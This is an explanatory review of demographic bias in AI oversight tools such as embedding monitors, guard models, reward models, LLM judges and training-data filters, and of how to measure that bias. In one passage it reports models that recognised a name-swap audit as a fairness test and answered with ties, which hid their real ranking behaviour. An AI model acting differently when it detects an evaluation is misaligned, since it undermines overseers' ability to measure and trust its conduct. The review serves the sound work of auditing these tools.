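# Demographic bias in embedding-based and model-judge oversight tools

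## What these oversight tools do and how unequal treatment is measured

An oversight tool is a model that filters, flags or scores the text or behaviour of people or other models. Platforms use these tools to check users' posts, chatbot operators use them to check questions and answers, and AI developers use them to grade the outputs on which they train new models. There is far too much of this text for people to read. An oversight tool has a demographic bias if it treats people differently by dialect, first language, race, gender or age when nothing in the content of their messages justifies the difference. A biased filter can block harmless messages from speakers of one dialect, or let through abuse aimed at them. If developers train a model on a biased tool's scores, the model can learn to favour one group's way of writing.

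Most of this oversight uses four kinds of tool: embedding-based monitors, guard models, reward models and language models acting as judges. Their outputs trigger different decisions, so the harm from bias differs between them.

### One message through four tools

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "My manager been on my case all week. How do I get him off my back?" It is a harmless question about work. African American English often leaves out the "has" that Standard American English would put before "been".

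An embedding-based monitor first turns the message into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts get similar lists. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that the Singapore government runs on its own services. An embedding model from OpenAI converts the text to 3,072 numbers, and a small neural network converts those to a score between 0 and 1. In the paper's tests, a score of 0.5 separated safe text from unsafe text. Such a monitor can block the question about the manager before it reaches a chatbot, or block the chatbot's answer before it reaches the user.

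Some monitors use no trained classifier. They embed two texts as lists of numbers, compute the cosine similarity (how closely the two lists point in the same direction) and compare it with a constant. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) reports nine of these among eleven candidate pieces of code, with constants from 0.30 to 0.95. Other monitors work on a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the chatbot computes as it processes the message. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors of this type, which Google now uses to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. In the simplest version, each token (a word or piece of a word) has an activation vector *x*, training on labelled examples supplies a weight vector *w*, and the score is the average of *w*·*x* over the message. A score above the threshold triggers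 some countermeasure. The check adds almost no computation because the chatbot has already computed the activations.

A guard model is a language model trained to label requests or responses as safe or unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) distinguishes between judging the user's request and judging the chatbot's response in light of that request. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), Qwen3Guard, a current example, labels each item as safe, unsafe or controversial, gives a category of harm and, for responses, records whether the chatbot refused. The operator chooses how to treat controversial items. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines a strict mode, which counts them as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. One service can therefore block a message labelled controversial while another allows it, and a guard model's error rate is hard to interpret unless the mode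 is reported.

A reward model takes the user's message and a candidate reply and returns a single number, but it doesn't block anything. If the chatbot drafts two replies about the manager, one in the user's dialect and one in formal prose, training pushes it towards the kind of reply that scores higher. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which a reply's probability after training is proportional to its probability before training multiplied by exp(β*r*), where *r* is the reward and β sets how hard training pushes. When β is 1, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of one reply over another by about 2.7. A small, consistent penalty on a dialect would therefore change how the chatbot writes to everyone, and no individual user would have a decision to appeal.

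An LLM judge is a general language model with written instructions to grade a response or choose between two. It takes a message and one or more replies, and returns a rating, a yes or no, or a ranking. Developers use these verdicts to decide which model is better. Companies also prompt general models to score people directly, such as job applicants.

### Three sources of disparity

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) tells a story of two engineers whose models have similar problems with different causes. One has a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's because it had too little data on women, and adding photographs of women improves it. The other has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates and rates women low. Adding data on women doesn't help because the labels are bad: they are ratings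 from people who had marked women down.

Monitors can be less accurate for groups whose language or dialect is scarce in the training text. On a test set of Singaporean text, the monitor that Tan and colleagues built had an F1 score of 88.1 on Singlish, the local mixture of English with other languages, and 66.6 on Tamil. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught, and 100 is perfect. The monitor's training set held almost no text purely in Chinese, Malay or Tamil, yet it scored much higher on Chinese and Malay than on Tamil. Every embedding model they tried was weak on Tamil, which suggests that the shortage is in the data used to train the embedding models. Adding machine-translated Tamil made the results worse.

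Label bias is systematic error in the human or machine labels from which a tool learns. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review the best-known case. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Annotators called the same tweets offensive less often when the researchers told them the likely dialect, so at least part of the problem was in the labelling. Agreement between annotators does not rule out label bias. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) describes cases of strong agreement with a large bias, and also annotators who disagreed often but whose errors cancelled out.

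Language and embedding models pick up associations during pretraining, when they learn from a huge body of general text before anyone gives them a specific task. To isolate the effect of pretraining, Christian and colleagues compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, starting from different base models. The model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" as a one-word answer for the greatest thing ever, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The experiment shows that reward models can inherit associations from their base models, but it measured values rather than treatment of demographic groups. Hofmann and colleagues did study a demographic group in *Dialect prejudice predicts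 AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They found that language models matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs based only on their writing, with no mention of race.

One tool can have all three problems, but they still need to be distinguished because more data helps with scarce data and does little for the other two. For example, Sabadin and colleagues point out that African American English is a variety of English, the language with the most data, so scarcity alone is a poor explanation for tools that misjudge it.

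### The matched-pair test

A matched-pair test compares the scores of two texts that have the same meaning and differ only in a cue such as dialect, name or stated identity. For the message about the manager, the tester writes the Standard American English version, runs both versions through the tool and subtracts one score from the other. Because one pair isn't enough to establish bias, the tester repeats this with many pairs, then divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences to get an effect size, Cohen's *d*. The tester doesn't need to know the right score, because two texts with the same meaning should get the same one.

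The idea is older than language models. *Aligning to What?* (2025) traces it to Lambert and colleagues, who in 1960 played listeners the same passage in two accents and asked about the speakers. The version with names comes from a 2004 field experiment, described in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under racially suggestive names. Callback rates differed substantially. To study dialect, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues used 2,019 pairs of tweets in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026). Each pair consists of a tweet that a statistical model had identified as African American English with 99.9% confidence and a Standard American English version written by a crowdworker. Language models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence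 and rudeness, either singly or in pairs, with and without a label naming the dialect. The gaps between dialects were wider when tweets were rated in pairs, so a test that scores texts one at a time can understate the bias of a tool that has to choose between them.

Matched pairs can also overstate bias, because language models react to almost any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence instead, the answer changed 14.1% of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain. A matched-pair test therefore needs a baseline of harmless rewording. It also needs to record the direction of each change, because changes that go equally often for and against women are noise, while even a smaller number is bias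 if they all go against women. When Yang and colleagues looked at direction in a set of occupational biographies, they found a small but clear gender bias. Counting changed answers also misses shifts that don't cross the decision threshold, such as a probability falling from 0.95 to 0.85.

Another difficulty is that names signal class and familiarity as well as race. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) concede in *AgentFairBench* that no test based on names can fully separate these. A measured gap is therefore a response to all three together.

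Models may also recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, with applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. When the models had to rank four identical applications under names of different races, they declared a tie every time. They also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and in both cases they usually described the exercise as a fairness or bias test. These ties do not show how the models would rank real applicants, so Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by varying the quality of the applications. In the disguised version, a candidate's place in the list mattered about as much as any demographic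 effect, possibly more. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one an earlier study had reported. Their null result is weaker for loans and triage, and it may not apply to dialect, which is a much richer cue than a name.

Even a perfect matched-pair test can't show how often a tool fails real users. The tool can give both texts in a pair the same wrong score, and the pairs researchers construct may not resemble what people in each group actually write. Measuring how often the tool fails real users requires counting its errors on text those users wrote.

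### Error rates by group

To count errors, an auditor collects messages from each group, obtains a reference label for each message and compares the tool's output with the labels. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the tool flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful messages that it fails to flag, and the detection rate is the share of harmful messages that it flags.

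Here is an invented example. Groups A and B send 10,000 messages each, and 100 of each group's messages are harmful.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate | 2% | 4% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 harmless messages | 198 | 396 |
| Harmful messages caught | 90 | 70 |
| Harmful messages missed | 10 | 30 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 31% | 15% |

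Overall accuracy is similar for the two groups, at 97.9% for group A and 95.7% for group B, but group B has twice as many false alarms and three times as many misses. Harmful messages are so rare that most flags are wrong in both groups, but only about one in seven flags is justified for group B, compared with nearly one in three for group A. Changing the threshold for group B cannot fix this, because a higher threshold would reduce its false alarms but increase its misses, and a lower one would do the reverse.

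Auditors who report only one of the two rates can draw the opposite of the right conclusion. A tool that cannot process a language will flag nothing in it and so have a false positive rate of zero, as Sabadin and colleagues found when they ran a keyword list on Hindi in Latin script. A gap in one rate also does not always mean that the tool handles one group's text less well. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that a single threshold will usually produce more false positives and fewer misses in whichever group sends more harmful messages. Groups A and B send equal amounts, so this cannot explain a gap between them. When the amounts differ, some fairness criteria conflict.

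The reference labels are the more serious weakness. Suppose the annotators share the tool's bias and mark 200 of group B's 396 false alarms as harmful. The auditor now counts 300 harmful messages from group B, of which the tool caught 270, or 90%. The tool also flagged 196 of the 9,700 messages that the annotators marked harmless, or 2%. Both rates match group A's. Errors in 2% of group B's labels have hidden the whole disparity, and the auditor could not detect this from the audit's own figures. This is most likely when the tool was trained on labels from the same sort of annotators who supply the reference labels.

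Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, studied biased labels in criminal justice, where risk tools aim to predict new offences but the data record only new arrests. They derived upper and lower bounds on a tool's true error rates for any given amount of unrecorded offending. In data on COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, some amounts of unrecorded offending would allow the true racial disparity to run in the opposite direction from the measured one. But in most of the scenarios they considered for one plausible amount, the true disparity was larger than the measured one.

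Auditors often have to guess group membership as well. Few people state their race when they post, so researchers infer it from names or dialect. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that errors in those guesses carry over into the estimated disparity.

### Why the gap between best- and worst-served groups looks too large

With more than two groups, the natural summary is the gap between the highest and lowest error rates. Sabadin and colleagues recommend publishing it, but they also show that chance alone can make it large. If a tool has a true error rate of 10% for each of ten groups, and each group has 100 cases, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured rates is 9.2 percentage points, even though there is no disparity. All three researchers have ties to a company that develops harm-detection systems, but anyone can repeat the calculation.

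The reason is sampling noise plus selection. With 100 cases per group and a true rate of 10%, the standard error of a measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 points, so one group can measure 8% and another 13% by chance. Subtracting the lowest rate from the highest selects the groups where chance moved the rate furthest in each direction. If the noise is normally distributed, the expected gap is a multiple of the standard error, which Morla and colleagues tabulate as 1.128 for two groups, 2.534 for six and 3.078 for ten. For ten groups, the expected gap is therefore 3 × 3.078, or 9.2 points. Adding a group can never shrink the range, so an audit that covers more dialects will tend to report a bigger gap even if the tool treats them all alike. The standard error falls only with the square root of the number of cases, so ten groups with 400 cases each still have an expected gap of 4.6 points.

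Morla and colleagues acknowledge that an early draft of their paper mistook a ratio of about 2.4 for substantial disparity. The ratio compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, and its expected value is 2.25 even when there is no disparity.

The usual way to estimate the uncertainty of a statistic like this is the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and measures how much the result varies, but it fails here. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, bootstrap intervals that should have contained the true gap 95% of the time never contained a true gap of zero, since a maximum minus a minimum cannot be negative. They contained a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, had already shown that the problem extends to most summary measures of disparity. Their remedy uses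 the variance across groups. The expected value of this variance equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' rates, so they estimate the sampling variance and subtract it. Bootstrapping adds more noise, so they subtract a second term to correct for that. On a standard dataset of incomes, a disparity that looked statistically significant under the usual measures was no longer significant after the correction.

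Sabadin and colleagues propose a permutation test for audits that keep the best-minus-worst gap. The auditor randomly shuffles the outcomes among the groups thousands of times, keeping each group's number of cases fixed, and recomputes the gap each time. The average of these gaps is the gap to expect under equal treatment, and the share that match or exceed the real gap is the *p*-value. Cases written from the same template must be shuffled together because they are not independent. The test must also count only harmless items for false positives and only harmful items for misses. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a moderation pipeline, applied that rule with a different test. Its largest gap between subgroups was not statistically significant, although it was well over the 5-point minimum the audit had set for taking a gap seriously.

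Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, at a baseline error rate of 10%, about 200 cases per group give an 80% chance of detecting one group whose error rate is 10 percentage points higher, and about 800 are needed if the difference is 5 points. These figures hardly change between five groups and twenty, but they apply separately to every comparison, and only harmful messages count as cases when measuring misses. If one message in a hundred is harmful, as in the example of groups A and B, an auditor who samples ordinary traffic needs about 20,000 messages from each group to find 200 harmful ones, and about 80,000 to find 800.

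## How text embeddings encode group identity and pass it to a classifier

An audit of error rates can show that an embedding-based monitor flags one dialect more often than another, but not why. The monitor receives only a list of numbers, with no field for who wrote the message. It can treat two groups differently only if the numbers differ between the groups and it gives some weight to the difference.

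### From text to score

A linear monitor multiplies each number in the embedding *x* by a weight and adds up the products and a constant *c*, which gives the score *w*·*x* + *c*. Take a matched pair in which *x*₁ is the embedding of the African American English version and *x*₂ that of the Standard American English version. The constant cancels, so the gap between the two scores is

*w*·*x*₁ − *w*·*x*₂ = *w*·(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

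Over many pairs, the average gap is *w*·*s*, where *s* is the average shift in the embedding when the dialect changes. The gap is zero if the dialect doesn't shift the embedding, or if the shift is perpendicular to the weights *w*. The embedding model determines *s*, and the weights depend on the labels.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how hostile a message sounds and one that is 1 for African American English and 0 for Standard American English. If annotators rate hostility alone, a classifier fitted to their ratings learns the weights 1 and 0, so dialect has no effect on the score. If they add 0.2 to their rating of every message in African American English, the embeddings stay the same but the classifier learns the weights 1 and 0.2. If the question about the manager has a hostility of 0.35, this second classifier scores it 0.55 in African American English and 0.35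 in Standard American English, and a threshold of 0.5 blocks only the African American English version.

Real embeddings spread information about dialect over hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of holding it in one, but the arithmetic is the same. A monitor that uses a similarity threshold instead of a trained classifier is a special case. If all vectors have length 1, cosine similarity is the dot product of the message's embedding and the reference text's embedding, so the reference text's embedding takes the place of *w*. This monitor uses no labels, so any group difference in its scores comes from the embedding model and the choice of reference text.

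### Gender in word vectors and in whole documents

Early work on this geometry used embeddings of single words. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied a popular set of embeddings trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word. The difference between two word vectors captures a relationship between the words, so "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", and also to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". When the researchers ranked occupations along the direction from "he" to "she", homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protégé were at the "he" end.

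They also found gender associations between words that are gender-neutral by definition. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of that association to gender. A tool can therefore respond to gender through a person's hobbies even if it never sees the word "she". They gave the hypothetical example of a search engine ranking computer science students' web pages that differ only in the student's name. The word vectors would lead it to rank John's page above Mary's.

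Gender is also easy to recover from the whole-document embeddings that current models produce. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, compared nine embedding models on 24,000 synthetic résumés, half of them men's. A small neural network that received the embedded biography and some structured fields identified the candidate's gender 96.9% to 99.5% of the time. After names, pronouns and titles were removed from the biographies, it was still correct 74.5% to 80.2% of the time. In both conditions, the network was most accurate with embeddings from the larger of two OpenAI models, so choosing a stronger embedding model does not prevent this leakage.

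Writing style can be a clearer signal of gender than a name. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that a linear classifier applied to the hidden states (internal activations) of a small Llama model distinguished a style associated with women from one associated with men with 98.8% accuracy. It identified the gender of the name in the sign-off with only 71.7% accuracy.

### An experiment with biased admissions scores

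A classifier doesn't necessarily use the gender information in its inputs. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested what happens when that information helps predict the labels. The researchers took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and embedded the résumés, essays, transcripts and letters of recommendation with an OpenAI model, keeping about 1,000 numbers per applicant. They left out gender and the other explicit demographic fields. A linear model could still predict gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%, meaning that, given a random man and a random woman, it would rate the man as more likely to be male 99.6% of the time. Names in the documents and pronouns in the recommendation letters made this easier, but the AUC was still 81.2% after the researchers masked such cues.

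The researchers treated the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then corrupted the scores by adding a random amount averaging *b* points to each man's score and subtracting a similar amount from each woman's. They trained a linear model on the corrupted scores, repeated this for values of *b* from 0 to 2.5, and "admitted" the top 20% each time. To measure bias, they used a matched-pair test. They made a male and a female version of every application, with different names, pronouns, titles and similar cues, and calculated the average gap between the two versions' predicted scores.

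They also derived what that gap should be:

gap = *g* + 2*b* × *p*.

Here *g* is the gap the model would show if trained on the uncorrupted scores. The labels favour men by 2*b*, because men gain *b* and women lose *b*. The last factor, *p*, is the change in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man when the cues switch from female to male. If the embeddings held no information about gender, *p* would be zero and the model could not pass on the bias in the labels. The researchers estimated *p* at 0.912, so the model should pass on 91% of that bias. The gaps they measured matched the formula almost perfectly.

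The formula gives men an unearned advantage of about 1.2 points when *b* is 1 and about 3.9 points when *b* is 2.5. As *b* rose, the share of women among those admitted fell steeply, to practically zero at 2.5. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified men displaced better qualified women.

The value of *g* was −0.67, so a model trained on the uncorrupted scores favoured the female version of an application. The gap almost vanished when Isley and colleagues gave the model a fuller set of features, including details of past academic performance, so they do not think that the admissions officers favoured women. They think the embeddings miss something that the officers value and that is correlated with gender, so the model uses gender as a stand-in. The linear monitor's weights, *w* = Var(*x*)⁻¹Cov(*x*, *y*), where *y* is the label, depend on whatever varies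 with the label in the training data. A classifier can therefore fail a matched-pair test even if its labels are fair. The researchers suggest the same mechanism as another possible reason why Amazon's experimental hiring tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", which is usually attributed to biased hiring records.

The two effects can also cancel. The formula gives a gap of zero when *b* is about 0.37. A matched-pair test would then detect no bias in the model, even though its labels overrate men and underrate women by about a third of a point on average.

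The collapse in women's admissions occurs in an extreme case, when *b* is 2.5. The labels for a man and a woman of equal merit then differ by five points, on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17. The formula also assumes that the bias depends only on gender. That assumption would fail if annotators penalised particular words or topics, although Isley and colleagues expect the main pattern to hold.

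In the résumé study, the gap between men and women was also smaller when the text carried less information about gender, as the formula predicts. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained their scoring models on scores biased by gender, then checked how many of the 100 best candidates, judged by unbiased scores, appeared in each model's top 100. With the original biographies, the models' top 100s included 90% to 98% of the best men and 35% to 47% of the best women. With the explicit gender cues removed and the same biased training scores, they included 78% to 86% of the men and 61% to 71% of the women.

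### How names distort similarity scores

Similarity thresholds need no labels, so they cannot inherit label bias, but names do affect their results. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) gives an example with three very short stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. The second retells this plot in different words, with a man called Jelani. In the third, Alejandro tracks the injured bird and eats it. Of the 14 embedding models tested, 13 rated the two Alejandro stories as more similar than the two stories about feeding a bird.

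They then took film summaries, made 20 copies of each with different names for the people and countries, and compared the copies. The average similarity ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 depending on the model. It was 0.78 for OpenAI's larger model, so a monitor using that model with a threshold of 0.8 would typically treat two copies of the same summary as different texts. The code described in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* used thresholds as high as 0.95.

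Manchanda and Shivaswamy repeated the test on book summaries that mentioned no places, changing only the names of people. For one widely used open model, all-mpnet-base-v2, similarity was 0.80 when the names came from many countries, 0.84 when they were all Spanish or all French, and 0.82 when they were all Indian. So more than three quarters of the drop from a perfect 1 remained when all the names came from a single country. The model reacts mostly to the change of name itself and only a little to where the name comes from, which is not yet a bias against any group.

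The same problem affects rankings. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four embedding models rank résumés by similarity to a job advertisement. When the researchers replaced the name on a top-five résumé with one suggesting another race or gender, the résumé fell out of the top five 46% of the time. Replacing a name with another from the same group had a similar effect, so the 46% figure alone is not evidence of severe discrimination. One model dropped 73% of its top-five résumés when the researchers replaced line breaks with spaces.

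On top of this instability, the changes also had a directional effect. Mistral's model, the one so sensitive to line breaks, dropped 63% of top-five résumés when a male name became female and 28% when a female name became male. The other three models showed the opposite gender effect. White men were most often the top group in Mistral's results, while a model from Cohere favoured White women and rarely put Black men first. Adding awards and activities that suggested the candidate's background raised the share of dropped résumés by 16 points for changes from White to Black and by 3 points for changes from Black to White. An operator can't use tests on one embedding model to infer which group another will disadvantage.

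### Similar vectors, separable dialects

Similarity scores for dialect look much more reassuring. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used EmbeddingGemma, a small Google model, to embed tweets in African American English and their human-written Standard American English versions. Pairs had an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. Translating the Standard American English text into another language gave 0.53 to 0.87, and randomly deleting characters gave 0.84. Dialect versions generated by rules scored above 0.98. By this measure, the model's embeddings of the two dialects are nearly equivalent.

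Yang also trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of nine language models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and it distinguished the dialects with at least 99% accuracy for every model. To test whether the way the models split words explained this accuracy, Yang made them read the text one character at a time. Accuracy was still at least 86%.

These two results are compatible because they measure different things. Cosine similarity sums over all the numbers in the embedding, so a difference that is small relative to the whole vector barely lowers it. A classifier can use a single direction in the embedding, so it can detect even a small difference if that difference is consistent.

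A rough calculation shows that a classifier could tell two dialects apart even when their embeddings are very similar. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.92 have a squared distance of 2 × (1 − 0.92), or 0.16. If only a tenth of this, 0.016, lies along a direction in which the dialects always differ in the same way, the dialects are √0.016, or about 0.126, apart in that direction. EmbeddingGemma's vectors have 768 dimensions. If texts were spread evenly over them, the standard deviation in any one direction would be 1/√768, or about 0.036. The two dialects would then be about 3.5 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them would sort about 96% of texts correctly. Real embeddings are not spread evenly, so this is only an illustration, but a classifier can also combine several directions.

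One measurement used EmbeddingGemma on tweets and the other used general language models on reasoning problems, so together they do not establish that dialect is 99% readable from EmbeddingGemma's vectors. Yang also compared hidden states within the same language models and found that high similarity did not bring equal performance. The African American English versions of the reasoning problems stayed closer to the originals than translations or noisy copies that preserved the meaning, yet they reduced accuracy the most, by 3.1 percentage points compared with 1.2 or less for the others. An operator who wants to know whether a monitor can tell dialects apart has to train a classifier to distinguish them.

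### Does bias in an encoder survive further training?

The experiments with biased scores show that a classifier can learn bias from its labels. A stronger claim is that the encoder, the pretrained model that produces the embeddings, passes its own associations to any tool built on it. If so, more biased encoders should produce more biased tools.

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, looked for this pattern in CLIP, a family of encoders that place images and text in a shared space. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy and different amounts of bias. They attached each to the same language model through a small trainable network, and trained the combinations on the same data to describe images and answer questions about them. They calculated 28 correlations between bias before and after this training, using several measures of bias by gender, skin tone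 and ethnicity. Most were weak and none was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (*p* = 0.06).

They attribute this to convergence. The language model was frozen, so the small network had to translate every encoder's output into a form that model could use. The average similarity between the ten embedding spaces rose from 0.940 to 0.994, and most of the initial differences between the encoders disappeared.

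However, this is weak evidence that encoder bias is harmless. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. An encoder's measured bias also depends on the images used. For example, the model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures with guitars. And a correlation across encoders cannot detect a bias that they all share. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys found that all nine of their embedding models revealed gender and led to large gaps. Ranking those models by how much they reveal would be little help in measuring the harm they have in common.

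Other studies disagree, partly because they retrain the encoder to different degrees. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that reducing bias in a text encoder helped classifiers later trained from it, including detectors of hate speech and toxicity. Ramos and colleagues cite later work by Steed and colleagues, who found that a text classifier's bias depended strongly on the later training data and not on the pretrained model's bias. They also cite Wang and Russakovsky, who found that a vision model's original bias carried over when the later training data was scarce or itself biased.

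Bias carries over more readily when there is no further training. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, matched images with text using encoders such as CLIP without further training, and found that bias in the embeddings reached the search results. For language models, *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that earlier work found weak links between internal and downstream bias after fine-tuning, and stronger ones when users adapt a model only through prompts. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) offers a further reason for the null results: many studies measured bias differently before and after adaptation, which could hide a real correlation. Its experiments used the same measure at both stages and found that bias transferred under prompting.

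These results suggest that an encoder reliably passes on information about group identity, but its own associations with those groups may not persist. That depends on how much later training reshapes them and how good the new data is. A similarity threshold involves no later training, so it is the most exposed to the encoder's associations. A monitor with a trained classifier may overwrite them, but it then learns from its labels, and the labels in common hate-speech datasets have a known bias against African American English.

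### Monitors that read embeddings or activations

Published results for recent monitors don't clearly show how much of this bias affects users. Tan and colleagues report separate F1 scores for Singapore's monitor in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. But F1 combines false positives and false negatives, so a low score for Tamil could mean that the monitor blocks harmless questions, misses abuse or both. A breakdown by language also doesn't measure differences between people who write in the same language.

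Kramár and colleagues rank designs for Google's activation monitors by a weighted error rate in which false positives count most. The weighting makes sense because an operator who blocks too many harmless requests will lose users, but a single pooled rate can improve while false positives for a small group get worse. In one design, the monitor classifies a message by itself when the score is very high or very low, and a language model reviews the roughly 8% of cases in between. If a dialect pushes a harmless message's score from the middle range into the high one, the language model won't review that message.

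Tests of a chatbot's answers can't replace tests of a monitor that reads its activations. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) reports an experiment in which four models guessed the gender of workers in pictures that didn't reveal it. The models called the babysitters male in 72% to 97% of the pictures, even though their internal activations for babysitters often leaned female. A monitor trained on those activations could learn a gender association that is absent from the models' answers, or even opposite to the one in them.

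The operator of a linear monitor can at least measure its dialect gap easily. The weights *w* are known, and running matched pairs through the model gives the average embedding shift *s*, so the average gap in scores is *w*·*s*. Like any matched-pair test, this requires no harm labels, but it doesn't measure each group's error rates.

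## Filters that choose training data

Encoders and language models learn their associations from training text, and automated filters choose most of that text. Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discard much of it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran standard filters on a random sample of the archive. An English-language filter alone left 28.2% of the text. A fuller set of rules left 13%, and adding a quality classifier and removing duplicates left 2.1%. When filters keep so little text, a small difference in how they score two groups' writing can greatly change each group's share of the corpus.

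### How the filters work

A word blocklist drops every document that contains a listed word. The best-known list was first used to keep bad words out of a search engine's autocompletions. Google researchers later used it to build C4, a widely used corpus of English web pages. Slang, reclaimed slurs and words for sexual orientation can trigger a blocklist, and some groups use these words more than others.

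A language identification filter estimates the probability that a document is in English and drops the document if the estimate is below a cutoff. The systems reviewed in *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) use cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.99. Foreign names of people, places and products can lower the estimate, and so can a passage in a second language.

A quality classifier is usually a small model trained to distinguish a reference corpus, such as Wikipedia or pages linked from Reddit, from ordinary web text. Some filters instead use perplexity, which measures how badly a model trained on the reference corpus predicts a new document. Others prompt a language model to rate the text. Topic, formality and length can act as proxies for the author's demographic group, because people with different jobs and backgrounds write about different things in different ways.

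Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that annotators have marked as toxic or harmless, so they can inherit label bias against a dialect or the name of a group.

Developers often filter captioned images by comparing CLIP's embeddings of the image and the caption, and dropping pairs whose similarity falls below a threshold. The caption's language affects the similarity score because OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. The score also depends on how carefully website owners caption their images, which may vary by country.

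### The C4 blocklist

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or 7.6%. They labelled each document with its most probable dialect, using a model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned, the category closest to Standard American English.

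The list removed many documents that its users did not want to remove. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the excluded documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Documents containing words for sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those containing other identity words. In a hand-checked sample, 22% of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

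### Sixteen filters and African American English

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters on RedPajama-v2, a large pool of lightly filtered web text. They used the same dialect model to extract every document with at least a 0.8 probability of being in African American English, and drew an equal number that met the same threshold for Standard American English.

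Of the 16 filters, one identified English, one detected toxicity, eight scored likeness to a reference corpus, and the other six relied on a language model's ratings, either directly or through a classifier trained on them. Thirteen, including the language identifier and the toxicity classifier, gave documents in African American English a lower average score, which makes removal more likely. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia as a reference, but that can't fully explain the exceptions, because three other filters also had Wikipedia in their reference text and at least two of them scored African American English lower. The 13 lower scores are not independent. The list contains only 13 tools, and the total reaches 16 if the four criteria of one rating system, QuRating, are counted separately.

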